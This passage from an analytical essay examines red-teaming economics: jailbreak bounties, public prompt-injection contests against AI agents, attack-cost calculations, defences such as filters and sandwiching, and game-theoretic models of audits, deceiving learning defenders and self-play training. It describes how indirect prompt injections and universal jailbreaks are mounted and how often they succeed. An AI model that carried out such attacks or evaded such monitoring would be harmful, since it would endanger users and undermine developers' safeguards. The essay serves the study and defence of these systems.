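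Bounties for serious jailbreaks were more restricted. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in August 2024 and up to $25,000 in May 2025 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across many dangerous questions. Both programmes were by invitation. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to use one jailbreak to get GPT-5 to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. Applicants had to be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and their findings.

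The companies have understandable reasons for this. A working universal jailbreak is valuable to the people the safeguards are meant to stop, so the companies want to know who has one. A tester also has to ask for dangerous information, and in an open programme the company couldn't easily distinguish her from someone who wants it. Anthropic also said in 2024 that it wanted to start small so that it could refine its process and answer every participant promptly, which looks sensible after what happened to curl.

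But the organisers of an invitation-only programme hear from few people who think differently from those they already know. Secrecy puts off academics in particular, because they need to publish and $25,000 may not make up for losing a paper. Somebody planning to misuse the model loses nothing under these rules, since he was never going to report what he found.

### Protecting people who test without an invitation

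Outsiders can test public models without joining any programme, but they risk losing their accounts. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, argue that companies' terms of service, and the way companies enforce them, discourage good-faith research. Some researchers fear that a company will suspend their accounts or take legal action over their tests or published results.

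These risks deter honest people more than malicious ones. A malicious user can use a disposable account and has no plans to publish. A researcher works under her own name and may need the same account for months. Suppose testing carries a 10 per cent risk of a ban. If a new account costs the malicious user $20, his expected loss is $2. If a ban would set the researcher's project back by $5,000 worth of work, her expected loss is $500. Stricter enforcement that doubled the risk would add $2 to his expected loss and $500 to hers.

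Longpre and colleagues therefore ask companies for two commitments. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from lawsuits if they follow reasonable rules, such as reporting flaws responsibly. A technical safe harbour would protect them from suspension. Many bug bounties already give security researchers similar legal protection. Longpre and colleagues argue that the companies' own access programmes are not an adequate substitute, because they include too few kinds of researcher and aren't independent of the companies' interests.

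A malicious user could claim to be a researcher. This matters little for legal protection, since a company or court can look at what he did before deciding whether the protection applies. Account protection is harder, because the company has to decide while the dangerous requests are still arriving. Longpre and colleagues suggest that independent organisations such as universities could vet researchers, which would stop companies from excluding their critics. But vetting also takes time, and if applications became as easy to produce as bug reports, these organisations would face the same backlog as the maintainers.

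## Public red-teaming contests: when the attack is what the organiser wants

An organiser can welcome a fall in successful attacks on a leaderboard. The same fall is harder to interpret in a red-teaming contest, where each successful attack shows the developer a fault. The model may have become safer, or people may have stopped looking for faults.

### A harder target or a harder contest

Suppose one attempt costs an entrant *c* and works with probability *a*. A success then costs *c*/*a* on average. The developer can raise this cost by hardening the model, which lowers *a*. The organiser can also raise it, often without meaning to, by adding friction that increases *c*, such as application forms, limits on attempts or test software that is difficult to set up.

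In this example, the organiser pays $100 for each success.

| | At first | Hardened model | More friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one attempt in the contest | $1 | $1 | $3 |
| Chance that an attempt works | 2% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Cost of a success to an entrant | $50 | $200 | $150 |
| Entrant's average profit per success | $50 | −$100 | −$50 |
| Cost of a success to an outsider | $50 | $200 | $50 |

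In both cases, anyone who entered for the money leaves, and the organiser receives no attacks. But a malicious outsider doesn't have to follow the contest's rules. Breaking the hardened model costs the outsider four times as much as before, while breaking the other model costs no more than before. The other model's faults remain because nobody found it worthwhile to look for them.

A larger prize would bring entrants back in either case. The size of the prize needed would show how much a success costs them, but not how much of that cost an outsider would also face.

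A limit on attempts can hide how vulnerable a model is. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), Jain, Hartmann and Li had three AI models attack one another in 945 trials. An attacker had up to 15 attempts per trial and could learn from the replies. Attackers succeeded in 108 trials (11 per cent), but in less than 1 per cent of trials on the first attempt. A contest that allowed only one attempt would therefore have recorded less than a tenth of these successes. In a smaller test, attackers succeeded in 13 of 36 trials when they could consult their earlier attempts, and in none of 36 when they couldn't. Such limits protect people only if the public product also has them.

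### The largest contests

Most of the recent contests test AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. Many concern indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page, hoping the agent will follow them.

Gray Swan, a security company, held the AI Agent Red Teaming Challenge with the UK AI Security Institute from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Entrants tried to make 22 models leak private information, produce forbidden content or take forbidden actions in 44 simulated settings, such as a medical office. New targets appeared every week. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* that entrants repeatedly succeeded against every model.

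Late in 2025, Gray Swan ran a three-week contest only on indirect prompt injection. Entrants had to make an agent do something harmful and usually also keep its final answer from revealing this. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that all 13 models were vulnerable. They selected 2,679 of the successful attacks, covering 41 scenarios, to test other models.

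| | Agent challenge, spring 2025 | Injection contest, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Attempts per success | about 29 | about 31 |
| Prize money per success | about $2.80 | about $4.60 |
| Prize money per entrant | about $86 | about $86 |

The similar number of attempts per success is probably a coincidence, since the contests used different models and tasks. The prize money per success is also a poor measure of what an attack costs, because Gray Swan paid 161 people in the agent challenge, an average of about $1,070 each, and everyone else worked unpaid.

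Smaller prizes have drawn just as much activity. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge* (2025) reports 370,724 attempts by 224 teams for $10,000 in prizes, or less than 3 cents an attempt. The security company Pangea offered the same sum in March 2025 and received nearly 330,000 attempts, according to its *Defending Against Prompt Injection* (2025). Many entrants must enjoy the work, hope to be among the few winners or want something other than money, such as a job. The top ten in the agent challenge won fast-tracked job interviews.

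Contests became more frequent and offered larger prizes in 2026. Gray Swan repeated the injection contest in the first quarter and in April, June, July and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) by the AI company Reflection AI. On 20 October it opened a larger contest, IPI Black, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. In August, the security company CrowdStrike announced a $100,000 contest, described in its *Agents of Chaos* (2026). OpenAI, Google and the engineering association IEEE offered $240,000 to entrants whose programs search for attacks automatically, according to *AI Agent Security Part 1* by the blogger pilkwangkim.

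### What a successful attack costs

In the injection contest, about one attempt in 200 worked against Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, and about one in 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least robust. Successes against every model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so entrants showed no sign of running out of ways to break even Claude Opus 4.5.

A model that takes 17 times as many attempts to break may not take 17 times as much work, because an attempt can take anywhere from a second to an afternoon, and an entrant may use a script to send hundreds of slight variations.

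Counting attempts before the first success has a different problem, because the count leaves out targets that are never broken. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested defences with an automated search that stopped after 800 attempts. Against the model GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, the search broke 75 per cent of targets, with a median of 58 attempts for those it broke. With a defence that repeats the user's request after any untrusted text, it broke 69 per cent, with a median of 38. The median fell by about a third, but this doesn't show that the defence made attacks easier, since dropping the hardest targets from the count can lower the median. A defence that stopped all but the easiest attacks would look very weak by this measure.

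The same study compared the automated search with a public contest that drew over 500 people. Of the 29 targets that both attacked, the contestants together broke all 29, while the search broke 69 per cent. The best individual who tried all 29 broke 75 per cent. The contest's perfect score therefore came mostly from having many people, so a developer worried about one determined attacker would learn more from the individual results.

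The hours an attack takes come closer to measuring the effort it requires. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, recalls that entrants in the company's first contest, in autumn 2024, could often break openly available Chinese models within minutes. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models took many hours, though usually no more than about a day (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 Frontier AI Trends Report states that the institute's own experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later.

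In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to get past its new filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, in an eight-level challenge. After five days, over 300,000 messages and an estimated 3,700 hours of work, four people had passed every level, and one of them had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the winners $55,000, or about $15 per hour of participants' work, whereas the same work at $50 an hour would have cost $185,000.

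Neither figure is the price of a universal jailbreak. The 3,700 hours include the time spent by everyone who failed, and the person who succeeded may have needed only a small part of it. A criminal who hired people at random would have to pay for the failed attempts too, but one who already knew the right expert would not.

The rules of a contest also affect how hard an attack is. In the injection contest, entrants could see the conversation they were attacking and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A real attacker would have to find this out first. The organisers also asked companies to switch off any additional filters. Both choices made attacks easier than they would be outside the contest, but the requirement that each attack work in a single turn made them harder. Dziemian and colleagues regard their results as an upper limit on how vulnerable the agents are to single-turn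 attacks.

### Who still enters

In the injection contest, Dziemian and colleagues found no clear relationship between how easily a model failed and how many people attacked it. Most models drew between 130 and 160 attackers. The organisers had hidden the models' names, so nobody could avoid a model because of its reputation. Entrants could still give up on a model after a few failures, and the most robust model received about 12,000 attempts, compared with 19,600 for the least robust.

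Fredrikson believes that, over a longer period, the number of people both able and willing to do this work has fallen. He attributes this partly to better models and partly to more complicated tests. Tricking a chatbot took only skill with words, and the best performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill. Part of this added difficulty is hardening, because real attackers need the same skill, and part is friction from learning to use Gray Swan's test environments, which real attackers don't have to do.

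Fredrikson told Kahn that the company's online community, about 15,000 people, hasn't shrunk but would have without a lot of effort. He was launching a redesigned platform for beginners at the time, so he had a reason to stress the shortage. The entry figures are inconclusive. Gray Swan counted 631 entrants in the 2024 contest, almost 2,000 in spring 2025 and 464 late that year, but the prize money also went from $40,000 to $171,800 and back to $40,000, which may explain most of the change.

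The number of entrants may not matter much. In the injection contest, the 50 most active people made about 88 per cent of the attempts, roughly 4,800 each. The other 414 averaged about 80. A barrier that kept out all 414 would have reduced the number of attempts by only about an eighth.

Screening entrants might still have been a bad idea. A single person contributed a whole family of nearly identical attacks, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. No organiser can know in advance who such a person will be. Requiring experience in computer security would probably have excluded the lawyer from Melbourne.

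Gray Swan is now trying to make it easier to take part. It offers beginner challenges that stay open between contests, and it gives certificates to people who complete training. For safety, it still requires people who attack with AI agents to supervise them, and it allows only vetted testers who have signed non-disclosure agreements to attack models without safeguards.

### Rules that set entrants against each other

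Red-teaming entrants attack a model rather than each other, but they compete for the same prizes, and the scoring rules affect what they look for and when they submit their findings.

Nasr and colleagues paid $200 for the shortest successful attack on each target, and a rival could "steal" the award with a shorter one. The rival wins by doing better work, so this isn't sabotage, and everyone has a reason to continue after the first success. But the rule mostly encourages people to shorten a known attack, when the organiser might learn more from a different one.

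A successful attack also scored 5,000 points minus its length in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. An attack of 100 tokens earned 4,900 points and one of 50 tokens earned 4,950, only 1 per cent more. For the main prizes, which ranged from $250 to $8,000, breaking another target therefore added far more points than shortening an old attack. Length mattered more for the $200 award, where a single token could decide the winner. If rivals can see the length they have to beat, the best time to submit a short attack is just before the deadline, as with a bid in an online auction.

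Prizes for speed discourage such waiting. The agent challenge rewarded being first to break a particular model in a particular way, as well as the total number of successes. In November 2026 the security company Cato Networks offered $10,000 to each of the first three people to defeat its new AI security tool, according to 商傳媒's *資安業者懸賞萬美元徵求駭客破解AI防護工具* (2026). Nobody gains by holding back under this rule. But someone who expects three others to be faster has little reason to start, and whoever finds a fourth fault earns nothing by reporting it.

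Microsoft gave bonus points to the first teams to solve a level and to teams that solved levels few others could. The second bonus encourages teams to attack hard levels, but it also penalises cooperation, because a team that helps another solve a level reduces the value of its own solution.

Paying more for hard targets makes sense because some successes are worth far more than others. When Dziemian and colleagues tried the selected attacks on other models, the 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44 and 81 per cent of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a much weaker target, worked on Opus. If every success earned the same amount, an entrant would make about 17 times as much per attempt from Gemini 2.5 Pro as from Opus. He would sensibly spend his time on the easier targets, where the organiser learns least, and hiding the models'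 names would only slow him down.

Rewarding the number of successful attacks also produces near-copies. Even after Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates, the family of attacks that worked in 21 scenarios consisted of 63 nearly identical submissions.

Repeated contests give entrants a reason to save attacks, because organisers share successful ones with the developers, who may then fix the fault. Suppose an attack would earn $500 now and, if kept secret, would have a 60 per cent chance of still working in the next contest. If that contest pays the same, waiting is worth an average of $300, so the entrant submits now. If it pays seven times as much, waiting is worth $2,100. IPI Black offered 7.5 times as much as the injection contest a year earlier. There is no evidence that anybody waited for it, but announcing a much larger prize in advance makes waiting attractive.

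Entrants can't easily hide an attack they have tried in the contest. In the injection contest, they asked for a verdict on only about a quarter of their attempts, but the organisers have a record of the rest. An entrant who wanted to hold back an attack would have to develop it elsewhere, for example on a public version of the model.

Copying is easier to document. The European Space Agency ran a contest in which teams looked for hidden triggers that the organisers had planted in forecasting models. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) attributes the best results largely to a method that one entrant had published and several teams had reused. These results arrived in the final days, but that need not mean that teams had been holding back. The reuse improved the scores, but the organiser received several versions of one idea.

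Entrants may also exploit mistakes in the judging. In the agent challenge, automated judges scored the attacks first, and human experts heard appeals. Appeals can correct wrongly rejected attacks, but entrants have no reason to report attacks that were wrongly accepted. Zou and colleagues used a stricter automated judge before choosing attacks for their benchmark, which presumably removed some successes that had already counted towards prizes.

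### Entrants who also defend

A few contests have let people defend as well as attack. In Tensor Trust, an online game from 2023, each player wrote instructions for an AI model that guarded the player's account and then tried to break into other accounts. A successful attacker took points from the victim. This is the closest red-teaming has come to Naroditskiy and colleagues' 2014 game, because breaking the model also hurts a rival. However, the stronger contestant in the 2014 game keeps her lead by attacking, whereas a Tensor Trust player could protect her account by writing better instructions but not by attacking a rival.

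At the SaTML machine-learning conference in 2024, teams built defences to stop a model from revealing a secret, then attacked one another's defences. Attackers bypassed every defence at least once.

Jain and colleagues ran a more automated version, Security Arena, in March and April 2026. Entrants submitted 21 attacking programs and 20 defending ones, all using the same AI model. The attackers won 3,439 of the 17,584 battles that counted, or about 20 per cent. Success rates differed by 26.5 percentage points between the best and worst defending programs and by 23.3 points between the best and worst attacking ones. A developer can therefore make attacks considerably harder without changing the model.

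Because a defending program could win every battle by refusing to do anything, the organisers also checked whether the defences got in the way of honest users. The median team's program gave a helpful answer to 96.6 per cent of ordinary requests at the first try.

In Freysa, a game that ran in November 2024, players paid to send messages trying to make an AI agent release a prize fund. The agent had instructions never to release it. The fee started at $10 and rose with every message, and most of each fee went into the fund. After 481 failures, when a message cost about $450, one player got the agent to pay out about $47,000.

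The price of an attempt rose 45-fold, but the prize grew too, and the last fee was only about 1 per cent of it. Anyone who thought a message had more than a 1 per cent chance of working could still expect to gain. Players could also learn from earlier failures by waiting, though they risked somebody else winning first. The design has a weakness as a way of finding faults, because the game ended with the first success and so revealed only one.

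### Comparing the same target with and without a defence

Nasr and colleagues' contest comes closest to testing what happens when an attack becomes harder. For each of five defences, they ran two challenges with the same task on six models, one with the defence and one without. Entrants didn't know whether a defence was present. The table shows on how many models the share of successful submissions fell, stayed the same or rose when the defence was added.

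| Defence | Fell | Same | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| MELON, which runs the agent a second time to check its actions | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| PromptGuard, a filter | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Protect AI Detector, a filter | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Spotlighting, which marks the text that the model should trust | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| All five | 10 | 3 | 17 |

Attacks succeeded more often with a defence than without one in 17 of 30 comparisons, and some differences were large. With the PromptGuard defence, for example, the success rate against Grok 4 rose from 1.5 to 8.9 per cent.

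The two challenges may have drawn different people or different effort, which is a likelier explanation for these results than the defences backfiring. A filter that can only block text should not make the model behind it easier to fool. Entrants chose what to attack, and Nasr and colleagues report no random assignment. Someone who had worked out how to break the undefended version might have used the same attack on the defended one and succeeded sooner. If such differences can hide a filter's effect, they can also hide or imitate the effect of a higher attack cost.

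Comparisons between contests are even weaker evidence, because the models, tasks, prizes and entrants all differed. No organiser appears to have randomly assigned entrants different costs of attacking, for example by giving some fewer attempts or charging them a fee. The records therefore can't show how many faults go undiscovered at a given cost.

Such an experiment would be cheap, but splitting the entrants into two groups would not work well. If 50 people do nearly all the work, each group gets about 25 of them, and one exceptional attacker could decide the result. An organiser would learn more by giving every entrant several targets and randomly choosing which targets have the fee or the tighter limit for each person.

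## Strategic attackers and defenders that learn

After a red-teaming contest, developers change their AI models in response to the successful attacks, and attackers look for new ones. The theoretical models of sabotage and auditing discussed so far mostly leave this out, because in them both sides choose at the same time and already know what to expect of each other. A higher attack cost can have quite different effects if one side can move first or learn from what the other does.

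### A promise to audit

In the earlier audit example, a higher attack cost let more attacks go undetected because the organiser audited less. This happens only when the organiser can't commit to an audit rate. If it publishes a rate of 91 per cent in advance and sticks to it, an attacker who pays $1,000 has a 9 per cent chance of gaining $10,000. That is worth $900 on average, so he stays away. If an attack costs $4,000, a rate of 61 per cent is enough to deter him. The higher attack cost then saves the organiser a third of its audits without letting any attacks through.

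*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) proves a more general version of this result. An inspector has a limited number of inspections to spread over a longer period, and the other player wants to break the rules several times. An inspector who can commit to a strategy inspects at the same rate as one who can't, but does better because the other player obeys the rules until the inspections run out, then breaks them at every opportunity. An organiser with a fixed audit budget should therefore avoid revealing when the budget has been spent.

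*Audit Games* (2013) applies the idea to a hospital that checks whether employees have looked at patients' records without good reason. The hospital also chooses how severely to punish offenders, and harsh punishment hurts the hospital too. The hospital still does better by publishing its audit policy than in any equilibrium where both sides move at the same time.

Such a promise is hard to keep. Once nobody attacks, every audit finds nothing, and the organiser could save money by quietly skipping a few. If attackers suspect this, they will start again. Choosing which contests to audit by a verifiable random draw, such as a public lottery, would make the promise more believable. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) treats the degree of commitment as depending on how much of the defender's policy the attacker can observe. An audit rate that outsiders can't see or infer gives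 the organiser little of the advantage of commitment.

The perverse result in the 2014 contest also disappears if the stronger side can commit. If she promises to attack with a probability just above 1 − *q*, the weaker side never attacks and she always wins. Raising the cost from 0.2 to 0.6 of the prize then cuts her attacks from 80 to 40 per cent of contests. Her payoff falls only from 0.84 to 0.76, whereas it falls from 0.8 to 0.4 when she can't commit. But few contestants could publicly promise to sabotage a rival without the organiser disqualifying them, so mostly organisers can use this remedy.

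### Who leads when both sides keep adjusting

The side that changes its behaviour more slowly can end up moving first, even if it announces nothing. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue this in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, using a spam filter as an example. If the filter stays the same for months, spammers can study it and write messages to suit it, so the filter leads and they follow. If the filter retrains every few hours and spammers change their messages once a week, the spammers lead, because they have to choose messages that will still work after the filter has reacted.

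An AI model released with fixed safeguards is like the slow filter, because attackers can try thousands of approaches before the next version appears. A service that updates its safeguards every night is more like the fast one. Zrnic and colleagues prove that play moves towards the outcome in which the slower side leads, if the speeds differ enough and the two sides' objectives meet some technical conditions. If both sides update about once a week, neither clearly leads.

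Reacting quickly can be a disadvantage in the audit example. Suppose the organiser can estimate how common attacks are and audits only when they exceed 5 per cent of contests. Attackers who coordinate can then keep the rate at, say, 4.9 per cent and never face an audit. The table again uses $100,000 of harm for each missed attack and a cost of $5,000 for each audit.

| Who moves first | Cost of an attack | Contests attacked | Contests audited | Contests with an undetected attack | Organiser's average cost |
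|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser | $1,000 | 0% | 91% | 0% | $4,550 |
| Organiser | $4,000 | 0% | 61% | 0% | $3,050 |
| Neither | $1,000 | 5% | 90% | 0.5% | $5,000 |
| Neither | $4,000 | 5% | 60% | 2% | $5,000 |
| Attackers | $1,000 | 4.9% | 0% | 4.9% | $4,900 |
| Attackers | $4,000 | 4.9% | 0% | 4.9% | $4,900 |

When the attackers lead, a higher attack cost reduces their profits but changes nothing else until the cost reaches $10,000. This arrangement is hard to sustain if the attackers are strangers, because each would like to make one more attack while nobody is checking. It would be easier to sustain if one person controlled most of the accounts.

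Zrnic and colleagues also show that a fast-reacting organiser can be better for everyone. In one of their examples, people distort the information they submit, up to a fixed limit, to raise a predicted score, as loan applicants might. The decision-maker wants accurate predictions, so it gives the information less weight the more people distort it. If it reacts quickly, people distort less so that their information still counts. When the limit is twice the distortion they would then choose, the fast reaction increases the gain in their scores from 0.4 to 0.5 and reduces the decision-maker's loss due to distortion from 0.4 to 0.25, in the example's units.

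Zrnic and colleagues prove this for two standard prediction methods, and their simulations of one method agree with the proof. But the result depends on people wanting the decision-maker to keep trusting what they submit. A developer that uses dishonest votes to push its model up a leaderboard may want this, since a ranking nobody trusts is worth little. Someone who wants to make a model misbehave once has no such reason to preserve trust.

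### Misleading a defender that learns

A defender that learns from attacks gives attackers a reason to mislead it. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019) illustrate this in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* with one guard and two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 if an attack on either target succeeds. The attacker gains 3 from a successful attack on A, 1 from one on B, and nothing from a failed attack.

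If the defender knows this, she guards A three-quarters of the time and B the rest of the time, which makes the targets equally attractive to the attacker. If she has to learn his preferences by watching him, he can behave as if A were worth only 1. She then splits the guard's time equally between A and B, and he attacks A.

| | Defender knows his preferences | Attacker misleads her |
|---|---|---|
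| Time spent guarding A | 75% | 50% |
| Attacker's average gain | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Defender's average loss | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Gan and colleagues prove that, in games of this kind, the attacker can always do best by making the defender adopt the strategy she would use against the worst possible opponent. She could have worked out that strategy without learning anything about him, so her effort to learn is wasted. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) extends the analysis to a wider class of games and proves that the follower (the attacker's role) can always work out a deception that is at least close to optimal.

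These results leave out the attacker's cost of deceiving the defender while the defender is still learning. A higher attack cost might discourage an attacker who needed many extra attacks to establish a false pattern, but it would matter little if the deception then benefited the attacker for a long time.

The defender can also commit to a rule for using what she learns. In the example, she could guard B 49 per cent of the time instead of 50. Someone who really valued the targets equally would then attack B, so the attacker has to do the same to keep up the pretence. He gains only about 0.5, less than he would have gained by behaving honestly. Gan and colleagues give a method for finding good rules of this kind, and it considerably reduced the defender's losses in randomly generated games. They assume the attacker never drops the pretence, even when he could gain by doing so.

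Another remedy is to learn more slowly. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, study an attacker who is willing to lose something now in order to mislead the defender and gain more later. Payoffs in each round lie between 0 and 1, and he values a gain in the next round at *γ* times the same gain now. If the defender waits *D* rounds before using what it has observed, the most he will give up in any round is

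*γ*^*D*/(1 − *γ*).

The more patient the attacker, the longer the delay has to be. These are the shortest delays that keep his sacrifice below 0.1.

| Value of next round's gain (*γ*) | Delay needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 rounds |
| 0.9 | 44 rounds |
| 0.99 | 688 rounds |

Someone who enters a contest once has no reason to mislead the organiser about the next one, so even a short delay is more than enough. An attacker who keeps coming back under new names is harder to deal with, because he can be patient and the organiser can't tell how long he has been around.

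Waiting also slows the defender's learning. The simplest way to add a delay can multiply the defender's losses by *D*. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that processing observations in batches avoids this multiplication for guarding targets and for setting prices, and instead adds a loss that depends on the attacker's patience.

The delay makes most sense for decisions about where to look, such as which accounts to monitor most closely, and less sense for repairing faults. If a developer can reproduce an attack, the fault is real whatever the attacker intended, and waiting leaves users exposed.

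### Why attacks come in waves

An organiser and attackers who learn by trial and error may never settle at the mixed equilibrium in the audit example. When audits are frequent, attackers lose money and attack less. The organiser then finds little and cuts back on audits, which makes attacking profitable again. Attacks increase until the organiser audits more often, and the cycle repeats.

*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies a broad family of learning rules under which players gradually shift towards whatever has worked best so far. It proves that if one side's gain is the other's loss and both sides use all their options in equilibrium, play almost always keeps returning close to where it started. Each side's average behaviour over time still approaches the equilibrium.

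The audit example and the 2014 contest aren't strictly games of this kind, since attacks and audits use up money. The theorem still applies because these learning rules depend only on the difference between a player's two options, and those differences follow the same pattern. In the 2014 contest, the weaker side's attack rate averages *q* over a full cycle and the stronger side's averages 1 − *q*. The theorem doesn't directly cover how often the weaker side wins, but its equations imply that this share averages *q*², as in equilibrium. Cycling changes when the attacks happen, but the weaker side still benefits from a higher attack cost in the long run.

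*Oscillations in the Enforcement of Law* (Andreozzi, 2002) reaches a similar conclusion for two large groups of inspectors and potential offenders. Enforcement and offences rise and fall, but offences average the equilibrium rate over time. These swings make it easy to misjudge a new policy. An organiser who raises the attack cost when attacks peak and measures the results in the following lull will see a large improvement that the change did not cause.

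The averages are less reliable under other conditions. The 2017 theorem describes players who adjust continuously, while real organisers change their rules in steps. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2019) shows that when the steps stay the same size, day-to-day behaviour moves further from the equilibrium and the average stays only approximately right. *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (2021) shows that if the game itself changes on a regular schedule, average behaviour may not match the equilibrium at all, even if the equilibrium never changes. An organiser who tightened security before every major release and relaxed it afterwards could create such a schedule.

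A laboratory experiment suggests that average play can also differ from equilibrium in games with more options. In *Testing the TASP*, Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2010) had groups of 12 people play one of two versions of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth option. In equilibrium, people choose the fourth option half the time in both versions. Learning theory predicts that they will approach this rate in one version, but that in the other they will cycle among the original three options and never choose the fourth.

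With high stakes, people chose it 38 per cent of the time in the version where learning should settle down and 26 per cent in the version where it should cycle. Neither theory predicted the rates well, but the equilibrium theory can't explain the difference between the versions. The 2014 contest has only two options for each side, so this problem doesn't arise there, but it might on a leaderboard where developers can choose among several kinds of manipulation.

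Chance can end the cycle. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) models a limited number of citizens and inspectors who adjust their behaviour over time, with some randomness, until one kind of behaviour disappears. High penalties make crime likely to disappear, so they deter it after all. Surprisingly, very light penalties also work well, and crime is most likely to survive under intermediate ones.

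This result comes from simulations and depends on a closed population, in which crime can't return once no criminals are left to imitate. An open contest keeps admitting newcomers, some of whom will intend to attack, so a lull in attacks is unlikely to be permanent.

### What a defender doesn't learn

An organiser that learns from attacks also needs enough entrants to find the flaws. Suppose a model has a particular flaw and each entrant in a red-teaming contest independently has a 1 per cent chance of finding it. The chance that all 400 entrants miss it is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or 1.8 per cent. If a fee or a complicated application process leaves only 100 entrants, the chance that they all miss it rises to 37 per cent.

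Whether this matters depends on what happens after the release. Suppose 40 malicious people then look for the flaw, each with the same 1 per cent chance of finding it. A barrier such as an identity check would reduce their number to ten. The table gives the chance that the flaw survives testing and at least one malicious person finds it, assuming the developer fixes every flaw the contest reveals.

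| | 40 malicious people after release | 10 malicious people after release |
|---|---|---|
| 400 entrants during testing | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 100 entrants during testing | 12% | 3.5% |

Raising the barrier to attacks after the release cuts the risk by more than two-thirds. Raising it only during testing makes the risk about twenty times as high. More worryingly, raising it equally at both stages drives away three-quarters of the testers and three-quarters of the malicious users, yet the risk still rises almost sixfold (top left versus bottom right of the table). A developer who looked only at the number of attacks would see a large drop at both stages and might think the model had become safer.

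The departure of entrants matters much less if they were unlikely to find anything. Suppose 20 of the 400 entrants are experts with a 15 per cent chance each of finding the flaw, and the other 380 have a 0.1 per cent chance each. The chance that everyone misses it is 2.7 per cent. If all 380 non-experts leave, the chance rises only to 3.9 per cent. If ten experts leave instead, it rises to 13 per cent.

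A small group made most of the attempts in the recent contests, but an organiser can't safely ignore everyone else if the experts share a blind spot. If no expert would notice a flaw but each of the other 380 participants has a 1 per cent chance of finding it, the flaw goes unfound 2.2 per cent of the time when they take part and always when they don't. Small barriers are therefore safest when the organiser is looking for familiar kinds of flaw and already has enough skilled people.

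A higher attack cost can also delay a developer's learning after a release. Suppose outsiders have found a flaw, and the developer notices one in five of their attacks and fixes the flaw as soon as it notices one. On average, five attacks occur before the fix, however often people attack. At 50 attacks a year, the fix comes after about five weeks. If a higher cost reduces attacks to five a year, the fix comes after about a year.

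The higher cost then mainly spreads the same number of attacks over a longer time, though it prevents some of them if the developer replaces the model in the meantime. If the developer replaces it after one year, the average number of attacks falls from five to about three, even though people attack only a tenth as often. The people who still attack are probably those with the most to gain, so the remaining attacks may do more harm. Better detection helps more reliably. If the developer noticed half of all attacks instead of a fifth, the average number of attacks before a fix would fall from five to two.

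These are simple calculations, and no experiment seems to have tested them. They also treat each flaw separately, but fixing one can fix others or create new ones.

### Models that train against attackers

Developers can produce some of the missing attacks themselves by training one AI model to attack another. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different responses and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high score. The attacker scores well when it gets a harmful answer from the defender, and the defender scores well when it avoids giving one, so each has to adapt as the other improves.

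Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained a single model to play both attacker and defender. Some requests were harmless but looked dangerous, so the defender couldn't win by refusing everything. Across five models and 14 safety tests, the largest cut in the success rate of attacks was 95 per cent. The attacks were 17.8 per cent more varied, by a measure of similarity in meaning, than those from an attacker trained against an unchanging defender.

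Liu and colleagues prove that if training reaches an equilibrium, the defender gives a safe response to every possible request. If any request still produced a harmful answer, the attacker could use it and the defender would do better to refuse, so the two wouldn't be in equilibrium. This guarantee is limited because "safe" means safe according to the model that scores the answers, which can make mistakes. The theorem also covers only the basic contest between attacker and defender, whereas the actual training included other rewards. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that learners in such games can circle an equilibrium without reaching it, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reaching an exact equilibrium is difficult in practice.

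In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft trained separate attacker and defender models in turn, keeping one fixed while the other learned. The defenders became about as safe as those from earlier methods and remained useful for ordinary requests. But the attackers increasingly repeated the same kinds of attack, and two techniques designed to prevent this didn't solve the problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that the defender may therefore be less robust to unfamiliar attacks. Liu and colleagues found more varied attacks when the defender also learned, but the studies used different training methods, so it isn't clear what caused the difference.

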